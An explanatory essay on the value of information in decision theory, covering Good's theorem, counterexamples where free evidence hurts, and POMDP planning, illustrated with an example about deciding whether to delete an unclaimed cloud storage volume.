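# Information-gathering actions: when agents should look before they act, and when they should stop looking

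## What is an information-gathering action, and what is it worth?

An information-gathering action is one taken for what it will reveal. For example, a doctor orders a blood test before prescribing, or a house buyer pays a surveyor before making an offer. These actions don't treat the patient or repair the house, and they cost money and time, so they are worth doing only because they may lead to a better choice. Statisticians, economists, doctors and roboticists have worked out when such actions are worthwhile, and most of their answers use one quantity, the value of information. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces its definition to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 textbook and a 1966 article by Ronald Howard made it a practical tool for decision analysis.

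The difference between gathering information and simply acting is one of purpose. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, a paper on planning for robots that cannot fully see where they are, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out that in general every action does some of both. A robot that stops to ask the way uses time and energy, and one that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

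### One decision, worked through

Someone clearing out a company's cloud account finds a storage volume (a virtual hard disk) that nobody seems to own. It may be a leftover test copy, or it may be live, meaning a running service depends on it. Deleting a test copy saves a little in storage fees, a gain of 1. Deleting a live volume loses 100. Leaving the volume alone gains 0 either way.

The *state* is the set of facts that determine how well each act turns out. Here, it is whether the volume is live. The person does not know the state but has a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Since there are only two states, the belief can be described by one number, p, the probability that the volume is live. The *expected utility* of an act is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For deletion that is (1 − p) × 1 − p × 100, or 1 − 101p. For leaving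 the volume alone it is 0. Deletion is better when p is below 1/101, a little under 1%, and leaving the volume alone is better when p is above that. A rule like this, which specifies an act for every belief, is a *policy*.

Now suppose the person can run a perfect check first. The person then revises the belief by *conditionalization*, which sets the new probability of each state to its old probability given what the check revealed (Bayes' rule). After the check, p becomes either 0 or 1. The person gains 1 by deleting the volume if it is a test copy, and gains 0 by leaving it alone if it is live. Before the check, the expected value of checking first is therefore 1 − p.

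The *value of information* is the expected utility of choosing after the observation minus the expected utility of choosing now, before subtracting any utility lost in making the observation. When p is below 1/101, the person would delete the volume without checking, so the check is worth (1 − p) − (1 − 101p) = 100p. When p is above 1/101, the person would leave the volume alone without checking, so the check is worth 1 − p.

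The check is worth 0.95 ($9.50) at p = 5%, 0.5 ($5) at p = 0.5%, and 0.0001 (a tenth of a cent) at p = one in a million. In the last case, almost any effort spent on checking is wasted, even though the loss at stake is still $1,000.

At 5%, all of the check's 0.95 value comes from letting the person safely delete the test copies. The check prevents no losses here, because a sensible person who couldn't check would not delete anything. It adds value by preventing losses only below 1/101, where the person would have deleted without checking.

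The two formulas give the same value at p = 1/101, where deleting and leaving are equally good and the check is worth the most, about 0.99. Delquié (2008), in *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, proved that the same pattern holds under quite general conditions. An information source is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options, and less the more strongly they prefer one.

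A check that costs something adds a third option to the policy. If it costs 0.1, the person should delete the volume without checking when p is below 0.1%, leave it alone when p is above 90%, and check when p is in between.

### Only an answer that could change the act has value

The same calculation works for any observation. Let V(belief) be the expected utility of the best act under that belief. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) defines the value of information as the average of V over the beliefs that the observation might produce, minus V at the present belief. In this standard model the value is never negative, because an agent can always ignore the observation.

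The value of information can easily be zero. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that it is zero exactly when some act that is best now would stay best after every answer the agent might get. In their example, an agent chooses among a bet on the first of two states, a bet on the second, and a safe option that pays 2 in both. The safe option is best as long as the probability of the second state lies between 1/3 and 4/5. An agent who starts at 50% gains nothing from evidence that can move the probability only to 40% or 60%, because the agent would take the safe option either way.

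This is easy to miss with perfect checks, because certainty usually settles the choice. Most real checks are imperfect. Suppose the cloud provider's console flags 90% of live volumes as "in use" but also flags 10% of test copies, because people leave them attached to idle machines. At p = 5%, a flag raises the probability that the volume is live to 32%, so the person leaves it alone. Without a flag, the probability falls to 0.58%, which is below the threshold, so the person deletes the volume. This policy gains 1 with probability 0.855 (a test copy with no flag) and loses 100 with probability 0.005 (a live volume that the console missed). The console is therefore worth 0.855 − 0.5 = 0.355, just over a third of the value of a perfect check.

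| Probability that the volume is live | Best act without a check | Value of a perfect check | Value of the console | Entropy that a perfect check removes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Delete | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5% | Delete | 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.045 |
| 1/101 | Either | 0.990 | 0.792 | 0.080 |
| 5% | Leave | 0.95 | 0.355 | 0.286 |
| 50% | Leave | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The most important entries in the fourth column are the zeros, where neither result from the console would change the decision. At even odds, a clean result lowers the probability only to 10%, still ten times too high for deletion. At one in a million, a flag raises it only to about nine in a million, and the person deletes anyway. The console has value only when p is between roughly 0.11% and 8.3%.

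People who value imperfect information by rule of thumb tend to overpay for it. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) describes an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The company's estimate of the well's worth is a bell curve with a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. If the company is indifferent to risk, knowing the true figure in advance would be worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results correlate with the truth at 0.5. Multiplying $3.96 million by 0.5 gives about $2 million, so the survey looks fairly priced. Bickel reports that practitioners and students find this argument compelling, but his formula values the survey at only about $0.83 million. The value is this low because the company already leans toward drilling, and a weak signal will seldom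 change its decision.

Extra options can also make a check less valuable. Suppose the person can take a full backup before deleting, and this option is worth 0.5 whichever kind of volume it is. At p = 5%, the best choice without a check is now worth 0.5 instead of 0, and the value of a perfect check falls from 0.95 to 0.475 because the backup already provides part of the gain. De Lara shows that for information to become more valuable whatever form it comes in, the person must face a second, separate decision alongside the first, with the two payoffs added together. Adding options to a single decision doesn't guarantee this.

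### Information gain is a different quantity

*Information gain* is a rival measure to value of information that does not depend on what is at stake. It is based on *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a belief is. Entropy is zero when the state is known, and for a yes-or-no question it peaks at one bit, when the odds are even. The information gain of an observation is the expected fall in entropy from making it. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) built on Claude Shannon's work to propose a measure of this kind for experiments meant to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision.

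Expected information gain can be a misleading guide to how much a check will improve a decision. At even odds, a perfect check on the volume removes a full bit of uncertainty and is worth 0.5. At p = 1/101, it removes only 0.08 of a bit but is worth twice as much. The contrast is greater for the console. At even odds, its expected information gain is 0.53 of a bit, but it is worth nothing because no result would change the decision to leave the volume alone. At p = 1/101, its expected gain is only about 0.025 of a bit, but it is worth 0.79.

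The mismatch between an observation's information gain and its value can be arbitrarily large. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves this with an agent that must guess two unknowns but can look at only one. The first is a fair coin, and a wrong guess about it causes almost no loss. The second is lopsided, but a wrong guess about it causes a large loss. An agent that goes by information gain always looks at the coin, because the coin is more uncertain. Suppose the lopsided unknown has a 10% chance of going the unlikely way, and a wrong guess about it causes 500 times the loss of a wrong guess about the coin. Looking at the coin is then worth a hundredth as much as looking at the lopsided unknown, and raising the ratio of the losses makes that fraction as small as one likes.

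The two measures are still related. Tuisov also shows that when losses are bounded, an observation with very little information gain cannot have much value. For the volume at one in a million, the bound on the value of a perfect check is 0.27, while the true value is 0.0001, so the bound is correct but very loose. The measures coincide in one task, where the agent's final act is to announce probabilities and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) argued along similar lines that maximizing expected information is a special case of maximizing expected utility.

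Information gain is so widely used for the same reason Bernardo cared about the special case. Scientists usually have no clear idea what a result will be worth, and they can compute information gain without one. The person with the volume does have a rough idea, so it would be a mistake to ignore it and count only bits.

### Three things one can be unsure of

So far the person has been unsure only about the present state, whether this volume is live, and they can settle that by looking. Two other kinds of uncertainty call for different actions.

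The person may not know how the world works, such as whether deleting a volume on this provider also erases its snapshots, or whether support staff can restore it within a week. Inspecting the volume will not answer these questions, but reading the documentation or deleting a worthless volume as a test might. Kaelbling and colleagues leave out this kind of uncertainty. Their planner starts with a complete and correct model of how actions change the world and what rewards they bring, so the only uncertainty is about the world's current state.

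The person may instead be unsure what they have been asked to do. A manager's instruction to "clear out the old test data" might or might not cover this volume, and nothing on the disk settles what the manager meant, so the information-gathering action is to ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the standard formula to language-model agents that are unsure of the user's intent. The cost of a question is the user's time and effort. At each turn, the agent estimates how much each candidate question would improve its final choice and subtracts the cost. It asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts. The test tasks include guessing an animal, where a right answer earns 1, and diagnosing a disease, where it earns 10. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level ignores this difference in stakes.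 Under the value-of-information rule, a question that raises the chance of a right answer by five percentage points is worth 0.05 in the animal task and 0.5 in the diagnosis task. If each question costs 0.1, the agent asks it only in the diagnosis task.

Formally, the state can include the facts about the disk, the provider's deletion rules and the manager's intentions, so the definition of value applies unchanged to all three doubts. In practice, the second and third are harder to put numbers on. The person can estimate from experience how many unclaimed volumes turn out to be live, but has to know the manager to estimate the probability that the manager meant something else.

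## Can free information ever make a decision worse?

The proof that the value of information is never negative depends on several assumptions. When one of them fails, a careful agent can have good reason to refuse free information, or even to pay to avoid it.

Most writers call the result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle that prompted the note. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined a bettor who calculates two different probabilities that the horse Eclipse will win, one from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it and the other from that fact together with many others. If a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence, as some philosophers held, both numbers are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer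 to bet on the second. Good answered that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility as acting on less, and often a higher one.

### The proof

An agent has to choose one of several acts. It can choose now, or it can first make a free observation that will have exactly one of several possible results. For each act A and result k, let f(A, k) be the part of A's expected utility that comes from the cases where k occurs. To calculate it, we multiply the probability that a given state holds and k occurs by the utility of A in that state, then add up these products over all the states.

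1. If the agent chooses now, act A is worth the sum of f(A, k) over all the results. The agent takes the act with the largest sum, so choosing now is worth that largest sum.
2. If the agent observes result k, it conditionalizes, which divides each of the probabilities in f(A, k) by the probability of k. Act A is now worth f(A, k) divided by the probability of k, and the agent takes the act for which this is largest.
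3. Before observing, the agent weights what it would get after each result by the probability of that result. The division in step 2 cancels, so observing first is worth the largest f(A, 1), plus the largest f(A, 2), and so on.
4. Let A* be the act that is best now. A* is still available after every result, so the largest f(A, k) is at least f(A*, k) for each k.
5. Adding up step 4 over the results, observing first is worth at least the sum of f(A*, k), which is what choosing now is worth.

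In short, the average of the best values is at least the best of the average values. The unclaimed storage volume makes a small example. At a 5% probability that the volume is live, the provider's imperfect console gives these values of f:

| | Flag | No flag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −4.405 | 0.355 | −4.05 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who chooses now gets 0, the larger number in the last column, while a person who checks first can pick the larger number in each of the other columns and gets 0 + 0.355 = 0.355.

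The two sides are equal exactly when A* is still among the best acts after every possible result, which is De Lara and Gossner's condition for worthless information. Otherwise, looking first is strictly better.

The theorem is about expected value, so true information can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case. In an example from Pettigrew, sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so the agent stays in. If it learns only that there is no rain, going out averages 10, so it goes out, and if the day is windy it gets 6 instead of 8. But before it learns whether it is raining, an agent that can find out has an expected value of 9.33, compared with 8 if it decides without finding out.

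### Forerunners, and Blackwell's ordering

Good did not claim much originality. Torsell finds Ayer's question in C. D. Broad's work of 1914 and in John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* of 1921, where Keynes called it "highly perplexing". Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s on two manuscript pages, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in an archive in 1986. Janina Hosiasson, who had recently spent an academic year in Cambridge, showed in a 1931 paper that over a long run of bets, a bettor with more information about the events can expect total gains at least as large as one with less. Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out the decision theory Good used.

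In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell asked more broadly when one experiment is at least as good as another for everyone, whatever they believe and whatever they have to decide. He found that this holds exactly when adding random errors to the better experiment's results could imitate the worse one. If a colleague reads the console and passes on the wrong result one time in ten, nobody should prefer the colleague's report to the console itself. When the probability that the volume is live starts at 5%, the console is worth 0.355 and the report is worth nothing, because a clean report lowers that probability only to 1.14%, which is still too high for deletion.

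Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of experiments unranked because each is better for some decisions. Consider a second tool that flags every live volume but also flags half of the test copies. When the chance that the volume is live is 5%, this tool is worth 0.475 to the person deciding whether to delete, which is more than the console is worth. But someone who starts at even odds and wins 1 for correctly guessing the kind of volume would be right 75% of the time with this tool and 90% of the time with the console. Good's theorem is the easy case of the ordering, where an experiment is compared with no information, since anyone can imitate having no information by ignoring the result.

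### What the proof takes for granted

Steps 1 and 3 assume that a gamble is worth its average utility and that everything has one exact probability. Step 2 assumes that the agent conditionalizes and then picks the best act, and step 3 also requires the agent to be certain in advance that it will do both. The possible results must form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each state, and the agent must learn which one. Finally, f is the same function whether or not the agent looks, so looking must not change the state or what each act would bring about.

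Skyrms illustrates some of these conditions with films in *The Value of Knowledge*. In an Abbott and Costello comedy, Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. In another case, a prisoner believes the villain Khan is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. Skyrms adds a compulsive loser, who updates perfectly and then picks the worst act.

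These are jokes, but each assumption has also attracted a serious counterexample.

### Agents who dislike risk

Many people would accept a lower average payoff from a gamble to avoid its bad outcomes. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which she defends in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), allows for this preference. The agent values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability, so that a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

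Suppose such an agent can take a safe act worth 0, or a risky act that gains 1 if some hypothesis H is true and loses 1 if it is false. A free test comes back positive with probability 0.2. The probability of H is 0.9 after a positive result and 0.4 after a negative one, so it is 0.5 before the test. If the agent chooses without testing, the risky act is worth −1 + 0.5² × 2 = −0.5, so it takes the safe act.

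After a positive result, the risky act would be worth −1 + 0.9² × 2 = 0.62, so the agent would take it. After a negative result, it would be worth −0.68, so the agent would choose the safe option. The agent would not regret looking in either case.

But the agent has to decide now whether to take the test, and at this point "test, then choose" is a single gamble that loses 1 with probability 0.02, gains 1 with probability 0.18 and otherwise gives 0. Its value is −1 + 0.98² + 0.18², or about −0.007. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of the loss, from 0.02 to 0.0396, and cuts the weight of the gain from 0.18 to 0.0324. The safe act is worth 0, so the agent refuses the test. An agent that maximized expected utility would value the same test at 0.16.

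The best-known evidence that people have preferences of this kind comes from Maurice Allais, who proposed two choices in 1953. The first is between £1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million. Many people choose the certain £1 million in the first case and the 10% chance of £5 million in the second.

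Now suppose that a draw from 100 lottery tickets determines the payoffs in both choices, and that someone offers to reveal whether the winning number is among the 89 tickets on which the options in each pair pay the same. If it is, the choice makes no difference. If it isn't, both choices become a choice between £1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of £5 million. Whichever of these the person would then prefer conflicts with one of the two original preferences, so for at least one of the choices, the person would rather not know.

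Critics reply that such a person can be exploited, because a bookmaker who knows their preferences could charge them a dollar for *not* telling them something. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* collects several answers. Such bookmakers hardly exist, and one could avoid them. The dollar also buys something, because a person who knows they will change their mind after looking never really had the option of looking and then sticking to their original choice. Expected utility theory has odd results too. Someone whose utility for money flattens out, and who would always decline an even bet to win $110 or lose $100, must also decline an even bet to win any sum or lose $1,000.

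Ahmed and Salow don't claim that these answers settle the matter. Their most useful point is that it is circular to reject risk-weighted theories just because they lead people to turn down free evidence. Weak evidence can move a belief away from the truth as well as toward it, and someone who thinks it reasonable to give extra weight to bad outcomes will give extra weight to the possibility of being misled. The critic needs some other reason to reject the theory. Kinney and Bright, in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, use the theory to help explain why members of dominant social groups may stay ignorant of their own advantages when the facts are freely available.

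### Agents without exact probabilities

In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler considers a ticket that pays €100 if Germany wins the next football World Cup. He would pay up to €10 for it, and he wouldn't sell it for less than €90 if he owned it. Between those prices he has no opinion. Theorists represent an attitude like this with a set of probabilities, here every value from 0.1 to 0.9, and update the set by conditionalizing each member.

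Updating can widen an agent's set of probabilities whatever the agent learns, an effect called dilation. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The probability of black is 0.5, because any surplus of black in one urn is matched by a shortage in the other. If the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the set of probabilities for black widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever urn it was.

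The agent can accept a bet that gains 3 on black and loses 1 on white. Before the agent knows the urn, the bet's expected utility is exactly 1. Once it knows the urn, whichever it is, the expected utility could be anything from −1 to 3. An agent that follows the rule known as gamma-maximin picks the act whose lowest expected utility is highest, so after learning the urn it declines the bet and gets 0. Because it can foresee this, it would pay any sum below 1 to avoid being told.

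In Wheeler's version, the agent bets on whether the World Cup and a coin toss "match", meaning that Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or that neither happens. The probability of a match is exactly one half. Learning how the coin landed widens this to a range of 0.1 to 0.9, although the coin has nothing to do with football. An agent that would have accepted an even €1 bet now prefers to lose 50 cents for certain. Grünwald and Halpern (2004) similarly argue in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* that an agent with a set of probabilities can do better by ignoring information, even information relevant to what it has to predict.

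One reply is to give up sets of probabilities. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that the only kind of theory they knew of in which an agent never pays to avoid free data is Bayesian theory with a single well-behaved probability function. Bradley and Steele think giving up sets goes too far, and blame the decision rule instead. They favor a more permissive rule, which allows any act unless some alternative beats it under every probability in the set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. The rule still permits an agent to do so, but no other rule does better.

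There is good reason to blame the decision rule in the urn case. If an agent were sure of any one division of the marbles between the urns, learning the urn and then choosing would be worth between 1 and 1.5 to it, so it would never lose by learning the urn. The harm comes entirely from using the worst case for each urn separately, even though no division of the marbles makes both urns bad for a bet on black.

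### Agents who doubt their own reasoning

People who maximize expected utility with exact probabilities may still suspect that they will misread what they learn. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that this suspicion is enough to make the theorem fail. His agent, Ann, can bet on heads or tails on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, or decline to bet. Either bet wins $1 or loses $2, so its expected value is −$0.50 and she should decline. Watching the first toss doesn't change this, because the tosses are independent. But she gives some small probability ε to falling for the gambler's fallacy if she watches, in which case she will feel 90% sure that the second toss will come out the other way and will bet on it. Watching the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, so she is better off not watching.

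Neth also gives a second case, in which watching the first toss can help Ann, as it couldn't in the first case. The coin now has an unknown bias, and seeing one toss makes it two-thirds likely that the next will land the same way. A bet on that outcome that wins or loses $1 is then worth a third of a dollar to her. She can also choose a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is worth −$2, and she will choose it if she reads too much into the single toss. If the chance of that is ε, watching is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars, which is negative when ε is above 1/7. When ε is 5%, watching is still worth about 22 cents.

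Ann may conditionalize perfectly every time. Neth's argument requires only that she isn't *certain* she will, and he thinks nobody should be. A stroke could prevent it, and psychologists have documented many errors that people make with probabilities. An agent that gave such errors zero probability could never learn to take them seriously, no matter what it found out about itself. Even if a rational person ought to conditionalize, it doesn't follow that they can be sure they will. Neth notes that the same applies to AI systems, and that the off-switch game, a model of a machine that defers to people, depends on information never having negative value.

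Neth also proves that for any agent that gives positive probability to not conditionalizing, there is some decision for which free information has negative value. The proof assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is best, which excludes an agent whose mistakes happen to lead it to the best act. Under the same assumption, self-doubt never makes information more valuable.

"Some decision" need not mean most decisions, and Ann's second case suggests that modest self-doubt should leave most free information worth having. The danger is greatest when a sound reasoner would gain nothing from the observation but an unsound one would act on it. The console is like this at even odds, where a clean result still leaves a 10% chance that the volume is live. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a clean result would tempt the person to delete, a mistake worth −9.1. The console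 gives a clean result half the time, so looking at it has an expected value of about −0.46, a loss of $4.60.

Neth thinks this explains some sensible habits. Teachers grade without seeing names, because they might give too much weight to a student's earlier marks. Investors avoid checking their portfolios every day, because small movements might tempt them to trade. Patients turn down tests for fear that they or their doctors will overreact to a slightly raised number. He extends the point to manipulators who say only true things, since a listener may fail to allow for how the manipulator chose which truths to tell. Other theories can explain the same habits, and Neth has no decisive argument for his explanation, but his doesn't require anyone to have unusual preferences.

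### Observations that blur

Ahmed and Salow's main counterexample changes neither the agent's preferences nor its reasoning. It uses the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of a clock with one hand and no markings. The hand can point in any of 60 directions, and someone who glances at it can tell its position to within one place on either side. If it points at 53, they learn only that it points at 52, 53 or 54.

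The agent can buy two bets. ODD costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the hand points at an odd number, and EVEN does the same for even numbers. Without looking, the agent values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. Suppose the agent looks when the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions it can't rule out are even, so it values EVEN at about 67 cents, buys it and loses. If the hand is at an even number, the agent buys ODD and loses. Looking costs the agent 60 cents wherever the hand points, and the agent can work this out beforehand.

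The proof fails because the possible observations overlap. "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54" can both be true, so they don't form a partition. An agent that knew exactly what its evidence was could reason backward to the hand's exact position, since only a hand at 53 produces the evidence "52, 53 or 54". But it is hardly believable that a blurred glance could reveal the exact position, so the agent probably doesn't know exactly what its evidence is.

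Some philosophers insist that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow answer that a principle as plain as "look before you leap" shouldn't depend on such a disputed claim about perception. They also hold that an agent can act rationally on a belief it doesn't know it has, as in the ancient story of a dog that comes to a fork with three paths, smells that its quarry took neither of the first two, and sets off down the third.

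Ahmed and Salow take most care over the objection that their counterexample depends on particular probabilities. Someone who glances at the clock might be 80% confident in the middle position and 10% in each neighboring one, and would then bet correctly and gain by looking. The counterexample requires more than 25% confidence in each neighboring position, with the price of the bets adjusted to match. Whether anyone's eyesight works that way is an empirical question. Ahmed and Salow need only show that it is possible, because they are arguing that the theorem is not a truism. They succeed in that, but the counterexample is much weaker as a practical warning against looking at clocks.

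The harm also depends on the bet. Pettigrew points out that, on a clock with twelve positions, the same glance is well worth taking if the question is whether the hand is between 1 and 6 or between 7 and 12. He also reports three conditions, due to the economist John Geanakoplos, that together make evidence safe for every decision even without a partition. First, the evidence must be true. Second, if the agent's evidence leaves a state open, it must also leave open every state that the agent's evidence in that state would leave open. Third, any two possible pieces of evidence must either exclude each other or one must imply the other. Blurred glances fail the second and third conditions.

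A possible repair is to update on the fact that one *received* the evidence, rather than on the evidence itself. Pettigrew credits Miriam Schoenfield with the proof that this is the best plan when evidence doesn't form a partition. In one of his examples, a fraud investigator has three suspects, and the chief executive's loyal assistant knows who did it. If it was the finance chief or the operations chief, the assistant will name that person, but if it was the chief executive, the assistant will say only that it was one of the other two. An investigator who simply believes this vague answer will clear the chief executive, while one who asks when the assistant would give it will work out that he is guilty. This works because the investigator knows exactly what the assistant said. In the clock case, the agent doesn't know exactly what it saw, and philosophers disagree about whether it can follow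 the plan.

### Predictors and opponents

Good's proof treats the state as independent of the act. Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory drops that assumption and values an act by how things are likely to turn out given that the agent performs it. Skyrms uses a variation on Newcomb's problem to show that the theorem then fails. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a psychological test predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

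Suppose the predictions are right 60% of the time. To an evidential agent, taking one box is worth $600,000 and taking both is worth $401,000, so it takes one. The experimenter then offers a peek into the opaque box, and adds that the predictions are just as accurate for people who peek. After peeking, the agent will take both boxes, because that is $1,000 better whatever it sees. But taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty. So before peeking, the agent values the peek at $401,000, and it declines because taking one box without looking is worth $600,000.

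A causal decision theorist, who counts only what an act brings about, takes both boxes with or without the peek and has no reason to refuse it. Pettigrew describes a recent result of Michael Nielsen's about a broad family of theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it. Only one group of these theories guarantees that information never has negative value. That group is a kind of causal decision theory and doesn't include Jeffrey's theory.

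In a game, the dependence comes from how other people act. Wheeler takes his example from the economist Martin Osborne. The second player can cooperate or try one of two grabs, and which grab works depends on a state that neither player knows. The first player can trust the second or play safe. If the first player trusts, cooperation gives both players 2, the right grab gives the second player 3 and the first nothing, and the wrong grab gives both nothing. Playing safe guarantees the first player 1 and at least halves every payoff the second player could get.

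When both players are ignorant, a grab is worth only 1.5 on average, so the second player cooperates, the first player trusts, and both get 2. If the second player learns the state and the first player knows this, the second will grab, so the first plays safe and the second gets at most 1.5. If the second player learned the state in secret, the first would still trust and the second would get 3, so the harm comes from the first player knowing that the second is informed. Used-car dealers have the same problem, since buyers who know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad may not buy at all.

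### Are the exceptions hidden costs?

Wheeler uses his coin and World Cup case to argue against what he reports as a piece of Bayesian lore, that exceptions to Good's theorem aren't really exceptions because the information in them has a hidden cost. On this view, making the cost explicit shows that the problem is an ordinary trade-off between the quality of a choice and the cost of making it.

The lore is right about some cases. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel, or the details of one's own surprise party. Knowing these things makes the novel and the party less enjoyable, so the information isn't free. Costello's test wasn't free either, because it used up the match. Osborne's game fits more loosely, because the first player reacts to what the second player knows, which changes the outcome of each of the second player's acts.

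In the risk-weighted case and the examples of the urns, Ann's coins and the clock, every act yields exactly the same outcome in every state whether or not the agent has looked. The expected harm from looking depends on what the agent then chooses. If we counted that harm as a cost, so that "free" meant "free of any such harm", Good's theorem would be trivially true.

A better account starts from Savage's explanation of why information can't hurt: "the person is free to ignore the observation." The agents in these examples know they won't ignore it. To test this account, suppose each agent could bind itself, before looking, to do what it would have done without looking.

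| Case | Without looking | Looking, then choosing | Looking, but bound beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted test | 0 | −0.007 | 0 |
| Two urns, gamma-maximin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann's fair coin, ε = 10% | $0 | −$0.05 | $0 |
| Unmarked clock | $0 | −$0.60 | $0 |
| Peek in Newcomb's problem | $600,000 | $401,000 | $600,000 |
| Osborne's second player | 2 | At most 1.5 | 2, if the first player can see the binding |

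Binding removes the harm in every row, but it would not prevent the harm from hearing the end of a novel or burning a match. Some harm therefore comes with the information whatever the agent does next, and some reaches the agent only through its own later choice. The lore accounts for the first kind. Osborne's game has something of both, because the opponent's reaction causes the harm, but the opponent is reacting to a choice that the second player can't be trusted not to make.

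Ahmed and Salow propose a principle that holds in their two counterexamples, the clock and the Allais preferences. An agent should be willing to make its *act* depend on the true answer to any question, if it can do so for free and can choose in advance how the act will depend on the answer. The proof is shorter than Good's. The agent can still choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is, so it keeps every option it had before and may gain new ones. The best option in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the original set. The argument requires only a consistent ranking of the options, without a partition of the agent's evidence or any averaging of utilities.

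The agent can use the answer without learning it. The person with the storage volume could write a script that deletes the volume only if no service has used it in the past year, and never find out what the script did. If the script can already act on that fact in any way the person might want, looking up the volume's history first adds nothing, because it makes no new plan possible.

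## How does a planner decide to look before it acts?

So far the agent has looked at most once and then made one final choice. A robot searching a building for its charger has to choose repeatedly, and each move changes where it is and what it can see next. Researchers usually model such a problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The model dates from the 1960s, and Kaelbling and colleagues helped bring it from operations research into artificial intelligence.

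### The model

The usual illustration is the tiger problem, which comes from Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. It can open a door, or it can pay a little to listen first. A POMDP has seven parts:

| Part | What it specifies | In the tiger problem |
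|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world might be | Tiger on the left, tiger on the right |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Listen, open left, open right |
| Observations | What the agent might perceive | A sound from the left, a sound from the right |
| Transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) | How likely action a is to turn state s into s′ | Listening leaves the tiger where it is. Opening a door starts a new round, with the tiger behind a random door |
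| Observation probabilities O(s′, a, o) | How likely the agent is to observe o when action a has led to s′ | Listening gives the correct side 85% of the time. After opening a door, either sound is equally likely |
| Rewards R(s, a) | The immediate gain or loss | −1 for listening, +10 for the treasure, −100 for the tiger |
| Discount γ | How much a reward shrinks with each step of delay | Varies between versions |

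The table doesn't label listening as an information-gathering action, so the planner has to work out when listening is worthwhile.

The agent can't see the state, so it keeps a belief b and revises it after every action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before o is taken into account. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states in which o was likely, and dividing by the overall probability of o makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so in that case the formula reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

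An agent can learn a good deal about its state from actions that change that state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. A robot can tell only whether it is at the goal, and 10% of its moves go the wrong way. At the start, it is equally likely to be in any of the other three cells. If it moves east and doesn't reach the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells become 10%, 45% and 45%. If it moves east again and still doesn't reach the goal, they become 10%, 16% and 74%.

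The belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the future. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to a problem in which the agent can see the "state" perfectly, because that state is its own belief. The value V(b) of a belief is the most that the agent can expect to earn from there on, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = the maximum over actions a of [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

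The first term is the expected immediate reward. The second is the discounted value of the updated belief b′, averaged over what the agent might observe. Cassandra and colleagues point out that the agent can't profit by deluding itself that it is in a good state, since Bayes' rule and a correct model determine its belief.

### How long to listen

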